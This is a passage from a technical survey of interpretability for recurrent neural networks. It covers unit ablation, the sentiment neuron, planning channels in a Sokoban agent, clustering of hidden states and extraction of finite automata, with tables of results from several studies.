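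Of the 1,300 units, only two consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance when ablated. Ablating unit 776 had this effect when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did when it was singular. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the loss was less than 10%.

| Example or test set | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
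| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Sentences from a corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Chance can't explain these results, even with 1,300 units to choose from. Each constructed condition had 600 sentences, so accuracy would vary by only one or two percentage points by chance, while the largest drops in accuracy are over 30 points. The main findings also held when the model was retrained from different random starting weights.

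Only the sentences with two nouns of different number distinguished units 776 and 988 from ten other units in the second layer. Those ten also gave the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9 while the network was reading the subject. When a noun of the other number followed, their AUC fell to zero because they had switched to the number of the latest noun.

Either of the two long-range units is a good readout of the subject's number all the way to the verb, but the network still handles plural subjects without unit 988 and singular ones without unit 776. A unit's accuracy as a readout therefore doesn't show which decisions depend on it. The two units also appear to rely on another unit, 1150, to signal when they should keep or replace their values.

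Removing either unit had little effect on accuracy when the subject and verb were close together. The ten short-range units helped with these easy sentences, and removing all ten lowered accuracy on them significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did.

### The sentiment neuron and its copies

An even more famous unit, later known as the sentiment neuron, shows how misleading a good score can be about where a network keeps information. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. They trained a linear decoder, with an L1 penalty, on those units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and one unit, the sentiment neuron, stood out in its weights. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit was 92.30% accurate, compared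 with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

They took the small gap to suggest that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in a single number. But the gap shows only that the other units add little to this one, which could be because they contain the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training decoders with and without the unit. The table shows the decoders' accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

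| Units given to the decoder | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Without the sentiment neuron, the decoder lost at most 0.7 percentage points, and on one dataset it did slightly better. Most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units also beat the neuron on the Stanford data. So although the neuron is an excellent readout, the same information is spread widely across the other units.

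This is weaker evidence about the network itself. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the decoder's inputs after the network had finished reading, so the neuron could still affect the other units during reading. Radford and colleagues changed the neuron while the network was running. Fixing it at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write negative ones, although these sometimes included positive sentences. The neuron therefore influences the output, even though sentiment can also be read from other units.

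Despite the decoder's high accuracy, a few words added to the end of a text could also change the label. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test example from the Stanford data, the accuracy of the decoder that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word made little difference on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but adding ten words lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The final activations thus give heavy weight to the most recent text. Averaging the activations over the whole text largely solved the problem, and accuracy on the altered Stanford data rose to 89.13%.

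*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a more recent experiment that removed units from a running network. The network had 50 hidden units and performed a task that requires comparing stimuli over time. Some of the units formed a striking sequence, each active at a different moment. Removing any one unit did not significantly reduce accuracy, and the two units whose removal did the most harm were not in that sequence, so the units that stand out in a plot may not be the most important ones.

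### Planned moves in Sokoban

The clearest recent case of readable units comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. Each channel has one hidden unit for every square of the board, and the units within a channel share the same weights.

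Many channels encode planned moves. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel indicates a planned push of a box to the right from that square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and assigned a meaning to 75 of them (78%), far more than Karpathy's 5%. The 75 include 20 channels for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the player and 29 that combine several directions.

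Single channels are enough for some questions but not others. They are enough to identify the next move, because one set of four channels has one channel for each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the player take a different move in 99.7% of cases by editing these four channels.

Reading the whole plan requires several channels. Each direction has three to six channels for box movements, and some cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, the second moves into a short-term channel.

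The copies may also speed up planning. Information can move only one square at a time within a layer, so channels for the same direction in several layers let a plan spread further in each step.

The labels passed two causal tests, although both tests changed groups of channels rather than one at a time. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 of them at random reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the plan. In the second test, editing the box channels changed the next move in 86.3% of cases, and editing the player channels did so in 53.2%. Edits based on trained decoders succeeded in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases, respectively. The difference is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the decoders' lower success rates to the weight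 they give to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The 21 unlabelled channels seem to contain some information about future moves, but in a form that is hard to recognise by eye. A linear combination of board features and future moves had an average correlation of 0.40 with their activations, not far below the 0.48 for channels that combine directions. With board features alone, the correlation was below 0.20 for every channel.

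Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed planning channels. An automatic search labelled a channel if its AUC for some kind of move was above 0.95, and it found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network. Training this architecture on this game therefore regularly produces readable channels, but the study did not test other architectures.

### When the units are the wrong place to look

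A unit's activation function can affect whether its meaning is readable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 short tasks and looked for units that served one task rather than another. They compared tanh with softplus, which is near zero for strongly negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones. For one pair of unrelated tasks, 74% of the units specialised with softplus and 30% with tanh.

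They then removed the units assigned to each task and measured whether performance fell only on that task. Their index of selective damage, which is higher when the damage is more confined to one task, was 0.59 for the softplus network and 0.00 for the tanh network. When they removed combinations of activations instead of individual units, the tanh network's score rose to 0.47. Its two tasks were partly separated along directions in the space of hidden vectors that did not line up with single units.

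The label in this experiment is the task, which stays the same throughout a trial, so the result is only indirect evidence about states that change from step to step. Tanh units can still be readable, as they were in the noise-trained networks with binary activations. If a search finds no indicator unit, the network may still have the state, but it may be visible only in the hidden vector as a whole.

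## Do the hidden vectors form one cluster per state?

The hidden vectors formed one cluster per state in a well-known early experiment, but most trained networks spread each state over several clusters. Cleeremans and colleagues trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and the letters along a path from start to end make a string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, and the letters that can come next depend on which arrow was taken, so the network has to keep track of the current node to predict them.

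After 60,000 training strings, the network classified 70,000 random strings without error, accepting the 0.3% that followed the grammar and rejecting the rest. It also predicted every step correctly in strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30. Cleeremans and colleagues recorded its hidden vectors on a small set of strings and arranged the vectors in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches. Vectors that belonged to the same node of the grammar sat on the same main branch, regardless of which letter had led to that node.

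The main branches split into smaller branches according to the path taken to the node. At one node, for example, the vectors after strings ending in VV and in PS formed separate subgroups, although both histories count as the same state. The number of clusters therefore depends on how finely one cuts the tree.

Networks with more hidden units than they needed could also pass the same tests without forming clear groups for the nodes. Their hidden vectors tended to differ for different arrows, even when the arrows led to the same node. This extra detail can be useful for other tasks. A network with 15 hidden units learned a version of the grammar that limited strings to eight letters, where the legal next letters depend on both the node and the position in the string.

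### From clusters to an automaton

An analyst can turn clusters into a complete automaton without knowing the correct one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden vectors and outputs.
2. Divide the vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, note which cluster the next vector falls in.
4. Resolve any conflicts, where vectors in one cluster give different outputs or move to different clusters after the same symbol.
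5. Minimise the result by merging clusters that no continuation can tell apart.

The two-unit parity network from earlier has three clusters, which give this table:

| Cluster | Hidden vector | Output | Next cluster after 0 | Next cluster after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | 0 | A | B |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | B | C |
| C | (1, 1) | 0 | A | B |

There are no conflicts. A and C have the same output and the same next clusters, so step 5 merges them and leaves the two-state parity machine.

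If step 2 had put B and C in one cluster, some vectors in that cluster would stay there after a 0 and others would move to A. The two groups would also give different outputs. These conflicts would show that the cluster mixes two states, even though the procedure uses no state labels.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The methods differ mainly in how they divide the vectors. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues cut each unit's range into q equal intervals. With N units this gives qᴺ cells, and each cell the network visits becomes a state of the automaton. With q = 2, three units give 8 cells and 20 units give more than a million. Most cells stay empty, so the automaton usually has far fewer than qᴺ states.

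This grid suits saturated units, whose vectors lie near the corners of the cube. With q = 2, the two-unit network's vectors occupy three of the four cells, one for each cluster. When units are not saturated, a boundary can cut through a cluster, or one cell can contain two states. Minimising can merge the parts of a split cluster, but it cannot separate states that share a cell.

Giles and colleagues chose q by trying several values on several networks and looking for a small automaton that recurred. They tested this method on a randomly generated 10-state automaton without looking at it first. Three of their four networks learned the 1,000 training strings. The same 10-state automaton appeared at q = 2 in one network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 in another. Other settings each gave a different automaton, usually a very large one. The recurring automaton was the correct one.

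The extracted automaton was also more accurate than the networks, which typically misclassified up to 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. An automaton returns to an exact state after every symbol, whereas small errors can build up in a network. Because the extracted automaton doesn't accumulate these errors, it can classify a string differently from the network it came from.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, focused on the quality of the rules that such methods produce. The choice of automaton matters because, as they note, the algorithm can extract more than one.

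Clustering algorithms place the boundaries according to where the vectors lie. K-means, described earlier, needs the number of clusters k in advance. DBSCAN needs a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours. It finds regions where vectors have at least that many neighbours within distance ε and joins regions that touch, so its clusters can have any shape. A related method, OPTICS, depends less on the exact radius. Mean shift moves candidate centres towards nearby peaks in the density of vectors and forms one cluster per peak. Its main setting is the bandwidth, the size of the neighbourhood around each centre. A smaller bandwidth usually gives more clusters.

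*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) starts from histories instead of clusters. It builds a tree with a separate state for each history, then merges states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions, unless one accepts and the other rejects. On the seven Tomita languages, the resulting automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on all the tests. The analyst still has to decide how similar two vectors must be before their states merge.

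### Measuring how mixed a cluster is

The largest test of these methods, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, scores each cluster by its ambiguity. Take a cluster k with n(k) vectors, of which n(q, k) have the automaton state q as their label. If the minimal automaton has |Q| states, the ambiguity is:

amb(k) = −Σ p(q) log p(q), where p(q) = n(q, k) / n(k)

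The sum runs over all the states in the cluster, and the logarithm has base |Q|. The score is 0 if every vector in the cluster has the same state and 1 if all |Q| states are equally common.

For example, suppose k-means with k = 2 divides 16 vectors from the parity network into a cluster with 8 Odd and 4 Even vectors and another with 4 Even vectors. The mixed cluster has an ambiguity of:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918

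The other cluster has an ambiguity of 0. Weighting the clusters by size gives (12 × 0.918 + 4 × 0) / 16 = 0.689 for the whole clustering. This equals the uncertainty that remained after reading one unit of the parity network, because that unit divides the vectors in the same way.

Because of the base of the logarithm, the same mixture gets a lower ambiguity score when the automaton has more states. In a ten-state task, a cluster with 8 vectors from one state and 4 from another scores only 0.28, although a third of its vectors would be assigned to the wrong state. Muškardin and colleagues also deliberately chose a score that does not penalise extra clusters, because a clean clustering with too many clusters is more useful to them than a mixed one with fewer clusters. The number of clusters therefore has to be reported alongside the score.

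### Results from 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues used 59 regular languages, the languages that finite automata can recognise. Most came from randomly generated automata with 5 to 12 states. For each language they trained Elman networks with tanh units, Elman networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones), LSTMs and GRUs. They trained each type at three sizes, twice per size, for a total of 1,416 networks, and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate.

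In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton and α is the bandwidth that the software suggests for mean shift. A clustering is perfect if its ambiguity is 0.

| Method | Setting | Average number of clusters | Average weighted ambiguity | Perfect clusterings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | k = n | 8.5 | 0.395 | 4% |
| k-means | k = 2n | 16 | 0.200 | 15% |
| k-means | k = 4n | 33 | 0.068 | 32% |
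| k-means | k = 8n | 67 | 0.018 | 58% |
| DBSCAN | ε = 0.25 | 210 | 0.290 | 14% |
| DBSCAN | ε = 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 47% |
| OPTICS | default | 156 | 0.134 | 1% |
| Mean shift | α | 1.35 | 0.878 | 6% |
| Mean shift | α/2 | 37 | 0.073 | 28% |
| Mean shift | α/4 | 136 | 0.011 | 96% |
| Mean shift | α/8 | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |
| Linear decoder | uses state labels | 8 | 0.004 | 91% |

The first row directly tests for one cluster per state, and k-means passed this test in only 49 of the 1,350 networks. That count may be too low, because k-means can split one large cluster and merge two small ones even when every state has its own cluster. But no method found clusters that were both few and clean.

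With k = 8n, the average ambiguity was low, equivalent to about 6 misplaced vectors in every 1,000 if spread evenly over an eight-state task. Ambiguity varied widely between clusterings, however, with 58% of them perfect and the worst at 0.67. An analyst without state labels could not tell from the average whether their own network's clustering was good or bad.

The linear decoder, a logistic regression, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. In these networks, each state has its own region, but a region can contain several clusters, and a cluster can cross the boundary between two regions.

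For DBSCAN with a radius of ε = 0.25, the weighted ambiguity is 0.290, but the plain average over clusters is only 0.003. This is probably because DBSCAN leaves isolated vectors out of its clusters, and the software gives them all the same label. If they were counted as a cluster, they would form one large, mixed group among about 200 small, clean ones. A single group with an ambiguity of 0.6 would add only 0.003 to the plain average. A smaller radius leaves more vectors out, so it doesn't always help.

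The 2023 preprint by Muškardin and colleagues has the same number of networks and languages and the same results for each method. In both versions, the text gives the linear decoder's average ambiguity as 0.0004, a tenth of the figure in the table. The figure in the text must be wrong, because the worst network's ambiguity of 0.935 alone adds 0.0007 to an average over 1,350 networks.

### Why there are more clusters than states

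The simplest reason is that a network computes its hidden vector from both the latest symbol and its previous hidden vector, so two symbols that lead to the same state can produce different hidden vectors. An automaton with n states and m symbols has nm transitions, so a network that gives each transition its own cluster has nm clusters. Cleeremans and colleagues saw the same tendency in their larger networks, which kept the transitions separate.

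The two-unit parity network falls between the two extremes, with three clusters for two states and four transitions. As shown earlier, a one-layer tanh network needs at least three vectors to solve parity, so some splitting is unavoidable.

In their preprint, Muškardin and colleagues also built tanh networks by hand with exactly one cluster per transition. They added noise to the weights, retrained the networks and kept the 95 that reached 100% accuracy. K-means gave a perfect clustering in 3 of these networks with k = n and in 90 with k = 6n. No task had more than six symbols, so k = 6n allows a cluster for every transition. Mean shift with a bandwidth of α/4 found 25 clusters on average, close to the average of about 28 transitions per task.

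Mean shift found 136 clusters at the same setting in the networks trained from scratch, too many for one cluster per transition. Some of the extra clusters probably reflect longer parts of the history, like the small branches in Cleeremans and colleagues' tree, and some may not be distinct groups.

When a state has more than one cluster, the number of clusters doesn't give the number of states, but the extra clusters do little harm if each contains only one state. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from several such clusterings, and all of them were larger versions of the correct automaton, which minimising could recover.

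### Mean shift's near-perfect score

Mean shift with the smallest bandwidth did better than the linear decoder, even though it used no labels. It was also the only method to pass a significance test for low ambiguity in at least 95% of networks. But part of this success is trivial, because a cluster with one vector always has an ambiguity of 0. A method can therefore get a perfect score by putting every vector in its own cluster.

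Mean shift sometimes came close to doing this. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the vectors, about 2,500 per network, because it is slow. In the most extreme case, it divided them into 1,448 clusters, an average of fewer than two vectors each. In a quarter of the networks, it found roughly 500 clusters or more, an average of at most about five vectors each.

At α/4, mean shift found 136 clusters on average, or about 18 vectors per cluster, and 96% of the clusterings were perfect. With eight equally common states, 18 vectors would almost never share a state by chance. So nearby vectors do usually have the same state, but this is weaker than clustering. It would also be true if each state occupied a long, continuous strip, which mean shift would cut into many pieces.

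Testing the clusters on new strings would help distinguish the two possibilities. The analyst would label each cluster with a state using one set of vectors, assign vectors from the new strings to the nearest cluster, and count how many got the right label. Muškardin and colleagues scored the clusters on the same vectors they had used to find them.

### Which networks cluster best

GRUs had the lowest ambiguity with every type of clustering that Muškardin and colleagues compared across architectures. With k-means at k = 8n, at least three quarters of the GRUs had perfect clusterings. Elman networks with ReLU units had the highest ambiguity, even with the linear decoder. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that hidden vectors can collect near the ends of the tanh range, while ReLU activations have no upper limit for vectors to collect near.

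Two types of linear decoder both separated the states perfectly in 278 of the 346 GRUs (80%). The paper reports 88%, which fits the preprint's total of 313 GRUs. In these 278 networks, the ambiguity of k-means with k = 8n never exceeded 0.034.

More accurate networks also tended to have cleaner clusters. Across all the regular languages, the correlation between a network's accuracy and its ambiguity was −0.80. In the networks tracked during training, ambiguity also fell as accuracy rose. Part of this relationship comes from the labels, because a network that had learned a slightly wrong automaton could have perfectly clean clusters and still get a high ambiguity score.

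### Tasks that need unlimited memory

Clustering did far worse on context-free languages, which can require unlimited memory. The earlier example, equal runs of 0s on either side of a single 1, is one such language. A pushdown automaton can recognise it using a finite set of locations, such as "before the 1" and "after the 1", and a stack that can hold any number of symbols.

Muškardin and colleagues trained 600 networks on 15 context-free languages, and all the networks were more than 80% accurate. A pushdown automaton has infinitely many combinations of location and stack, so they tried three simpler sets of labels. The table compares the results for these labels with the results for regular languages.

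| Labels | Perfect with linear decoder | Perfect with k-means, k = 8n | Average ambiguity with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular languages: state | 91% | 58% | 0.018 |
| Context-free: location | 7% | 2% | 0.245 |
| Context-free: location and stack size | 5% | 3% | 0.234 |
| Context-free: location and top of stack | 6% | 3% | 0.241 |

The correlation between accuracy and ambiguity also disappeared (−0.01). Even a network that had learned its task well was unlikely to have clean clusters. Muškardin and colleagues therefore advise against relying on clustering alone for networks that process natural language, although they did not test any such networks.

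A network that counts is unlikely to form a small number of clusters, because it can store the count in a graded activation. The vectors for counts of 5 and 6 may then be neighbouring points on a line. Longer strings need more such points, so any fixed number of clusters eventually becomes too small.

The choice of labels may also explain part of the drop in performance. A correct network has to distinguish the states of a minimal automaton, but not the locations of a particular pushdown automaton. Two different combinations of location and stack can give the same answers on every continuation, and a network may then treat them as one. The drop is too large to ignore, but it is less direct evidence about a network's organisation than the results for regular languages.

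### Extraction in 2026

Researchers still use clustering to extract automata, but newer methods also correct the clusters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) aims to produce a useful program rather than to explain the network. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it moves between states. For example, it can turn "run" and a tag for the third person singular into "runs". Building one by hand for a single language took an expert about 40 hours.

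Ginn and colleagues train an Elman network to produce the output symbols, with a penalty for updates that magnify differences between hidden vectors. They then group the vectors with k-means and keep the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. If two conflicting transitions are both common, they train a classifier to split the cluster between them. Splitting a cluster can create new conflicts in the clusters that lead to it, so they check those again. Finally, they minimise the resulting transducer.

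The method also runs the network on artificial strings, because the transducer would otherwise lack any transition that never occurs in the data. In an experiment on four datasets, leaving these strings out lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation tasks.

On word inflection in 22 languages, the extracted transducers had a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 95% for transducers written by experts. The extracted transducers matched the expert-written ones in Cebuano and Tajik. In every language except Swahili, they beat two standard algorithms that use no neural network. Their accuracy was much lower for converting spelling to pronunciation, between 6% and 60%. The sound of a letter can depend on the letters after it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent", but the network has to produce the sound before it reads them.

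The Cebuano transducer has 280 states and the expert's has 30, although they are equally accurate on the test words. Minimising removes only states that make no difference to the output. Most of the extra states must therefore affect what the transducer does on some input, even if that input isn't a word anyone would use.

GRUs had the cleanest clusters in Muškardin and colleagues' experiments. A GRU is a gated network whose hidden vector is its whole memory. Ginn and colleagues avoided gated networks, partly because they regard the next hidden vector in such a network as depending on more than the current one, but this isn't true of a GRU.

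Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, go further and prove that extracted automata are correct. They train linear recurrent networks to act as controllers that read a symbol on a grid, write a symbol and move, much as a person does long multiplication on squared paper. The training data includes an expert program's actions but not its internal states. One task is universal simulation, which means running any program for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer.

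The extraction method needs no preset number of clusters. It links every pair of hidden vectors within a distance ε and treats each connected group as a state. If vectors in one group lead to different actions after the same symbol, the method halves ε and starts again. If they lead to the same action but to vectors in different groups, it merges those groups and repeats the check.

A small enough ε would remove all conflicts by giving every vector its own group, much as mean shift nearly did. Papazov and colleagues therefore also check whether the automaton stops changing as they add more runs of the network. If every vector had its own group, new vectors would keep adding states. The automaton stopped changing after the fourth of 100 runs for binary addition and after the 23rd run for universal simulation.

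After minimisation, the extracted automata had 22 states for binary addition, 61 for binary multiplication and 44 for universal simulation, compared with 11, 32 and 15 in the expert programs. Some of the extra states may remain because the method leaves unobserved transitions undefined and keeps two states separate if a transition is defined for only one of them.

The extracted automata differ in size from the expert programs but take the same actions on every valid input, whatever its length. Papazov and colleagues proved this for binary and decimal addition and multiplication and for universal simulation. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them, using a program to check the transitions.

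These proofs apply to the extracted automata. They extend to the networks only if no further run would change the automaton. A finite number of runs can support this condition but cannot prove it. The support is weakest for decimal multiplication, where the automaton kept changing until the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.

A second type of controller makes clustering unnecessary. Its activations are never negative and add up to 1, and extra training pushes one activation towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Each hidden unit then stands for one state, and the largest weights give the transitions.

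For these controllers, Papazov and colleagues state the condition for equivalence as an inequality:

μ > ε + 2ρ

Here μ is the smallest margin by which the correct action's score exceeds any other's when the activations are exactly 0 and 1. The number ε now bounds the activations' total deviation from those values across all units, and ρ bounds the rounding error in each action's score. The deviation can reduce the margin by at most ε. Rounding can reduce it by at most 2ρ, because it can lower the correct action's score by up to ρ and raise another action's by up to ρ. If the inequality holds at every step, the network always chooses the same action as the automaton.

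The trained weights gave nearly exact transitions, with at least 99.9999% of the weight in each column on a single entry. But tiny errors could add up in runs that last tens of millions of steps, so the limit on how far the hidden vectors stray remains an assumption.

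## Are the clusters real states or products of the analysis?

Clusters can be either, and a cluster plot alone doesn't show which. Extraction methods return an automaton for almost any system, even one with infinitely many states, and clusters that match the task may reflect only the last few symbols. The strongest evidence that clusters are real is how the network updates its hidden vectors. If every symbol moves all the vectors in each region well inside the region for the next state, the regions act as states on inputs of any length.

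### A different machine for every grid

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extraction methods group vectors by closeness and ignore the standard definition of a state, under which two input histories share a state if every continuation produces the same outputs from both. Grouping by closeness works only if close vectors stay close as the network reads more input.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result, written x → 2x mod 1. The rule takes no input, so it resembles a one-unit memory that reads the same symbol again and again. Suppose an analyst divides the range into equal cells, labels them A, B, C and so on from left to right, and notes which cells can follow which:

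| Cells | Possible next cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | A → A or B; B → A or B |
| 3 | A → A or B; B → A or C; C → B or C |
| 4 | A → A or B; B → C or D; C → A or B; D → C or D |

Each grid gives a different machine. With three cells, C never directly follows A, but this apparent rule of the system depends on where the analyst drew the boundaries. A finer grid doesn't resolve the conflicts, because doubling stretches every cell to twice its width. Each cell therefore leads to two cells, however small the cells are.

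Small differences inside a cell also grow. Suppose the output is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.1 and from 0.101, the system gives the same outputs for eight steps. At the ninth, the values are 0.2 and 0.712, so the outputs differ. Any two starting values eventually give different outputs, because the outputs are the binary digits of the starting value. The system therefore has infinitely many states, although every grid gives a finite list.

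A short recording can hide this. Starting from exactly 0.2, the values cycle through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and the four-cell grid turns them into a four-state machine with no conflicts. Runs from other starting points would introduce conflicts, so it matters whether an extracted automaton stops changing as the analyst adds more runs.

Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen specified the weights of a network with three tanh units and no input, and started it from 1,000 hidden vectors within 0.01 of their common centre. After one step, they all still gave the same output. After 17 steps, some gave one output and some the other, and after 50, they had spread across the whole region the network visits.

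Kolen also argues that the choice of regions can change the kind of machine an analyst seems to need. In one example, a dot on a spinning wheel is observed at regular intervals. Recording whether the dot is on the left or the right gives alternating runs of l's and r's whose lengths differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can be arbitrarily long, so recognising these sequences requires a stack. With three regions instead of two, three runs have to match, and one stack is no longer enough, even though the wheels are the same. But we can conclude less from this example about a single trained network, because one wheel at a fixed speed produces only a few run lengths.

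The objection also matters less to people who only want a useful automaton, as Ginn and colleagues do, because they can test the automaton itself, regardless of what the network was doing.

### Refining the grid as a test

If a network acts as a finite automaton, the extracted machine should eventually stop changing as the grid gets finer. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) applied this test to second-order networks with two hidden units, trained on small sets of strings from the seven Tomita languages.

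Their method also uses Kolen's definition of a state. It first divides the hidden vectors into those the network accepts and those it rejects. Whenever a symbol takes members of one group to different groups, the method splits that group, and it repeats this until no more splits are needed. They proved that if this process ends in a machine without conflicts, the machine matches the network exactly. On a computer they had to round the hidden vectors to a grid, so their results are strong evidence rather than proof.

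The table gives the number of states in the largest machine at two grid sizes. For languages 4 and 6, it also gives the numbers for the same network after further training.

| Tomita language | Smallest automaton found by Tomita | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, training set learned | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, trained further | 4 | 4 | 4 |
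| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, training set learned | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, trained further | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Every network had learned all its training strings, but the machines for languages 2, 3 and 7 kept growing as the grid became finer, even after 10,000 rounds of training. These networks probably aren't finite automata and fit the training strings in some other way. An analyst who used only one coarse grid would have extracted a finite machine and not seen this growth.

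A network can change abruptly to finite-state behaviour. In one round of training, the network for language 4 went from a machine with 2,564 states on the finer grid to the correct four-state machine, although its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004.

Conversely, a network can have real states that don't look like clusters. The hidden vectors of the network for language 5 show no obvious clusters, and a coarse grid gives too many states, but the finer grid gives a machine with only seven.

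### Clusters before training

Clusters can appear before a network has learned anything. Training usually starts from small random weights. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that the hidden vectors of networks with such weights already form clusters. Each cluster corresponds to a particular sequence of recent symbols, such as 0 then 1.

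Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that a machine that remembers only the last n symbols, called a definite memory machine, can imitate such a network as closely as one likes if n is large enough. With small weights and a squashing function such as tanh, the network's update is a contraction, so it brings any two hidden vectors closer together when they receive the same symbol. If each step multiplies their distance by at most some number c below 1, then n shared symbols multiply it by at most cⁿ, and older symbols have less and less effect on the hidden vector.

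One hidden unit is enough to see the effect. Let s be 1 when the symbol is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and let the unit follow this rule, starting from 0:

h′ = tanh(0.3h + 0.5s)

From the second symbol on, its activation falls into four separate ranges:

| Last two symbols | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.59 to −0.53 |
| 1, 0 | −0.39 to −0.31 |
| 0, 1 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| 1, 1 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

An analyst could extract a four-state automaton from these clusters without conflicts. The automaton would describe the unit correctly but be unrelated to any task.

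Such clusters are more misleading for some tasks than for others. To tell whether a string ends in 01, the network needs no more state than this untrained unit already holds. But for parity on random bits, the last two symbols carry no information about the state of a longer string, so every cluster is half Even and half Odd.

The grammar in Cleeremans and colleagues' early experiment is closer to the first case. The last two letters always determine the current node, if the start marker counts as a letter. An untrained network that separates histories by their last two letters would therefore also separate the nodes. But recent letters can't explain the main branches of the experiment's cluster tree, which grouped vectors for the same node together whichever letter had led there. An untrained network would tend to group histories by their last letter instead.

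A cluster plot therefore needs two controls: the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, and a task or set of test strings in which recent symbols don't determine the state. In the clustering survey by Muškardin and colleagues, ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose, which suggests that training added structure the untrained network lacked.

A network that contracts everywhere can't solve parity at all lengths. The histories 0 and 1 have different parities, but a long enough run of 0s after each would bring their hidden vectors too close for any readout to tell apart. Ginn and colleagues' penalty on updates that magnify differences could cause the same problem. If it forced every update to contract, the network would gradually forget the grammatical tags at the start of each word in their inflection task. They treat the penalty's strength as a setting to tune.

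### What robustness guarantees

Kolen's objection doesn't apply to a network that stays correct despite noise. If small differences between its hidden vectors could grow until they changed the answer, noise would eventually make the network wrong.

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes the resulting structure, in which each automaton state has its own closed region of hidden vectors. The regions don't overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, so it contains a whole ball of vectors and not just isolated points. The region for a state can consist of all the vectors from which the network would give the same answers as the automaton started in that state.

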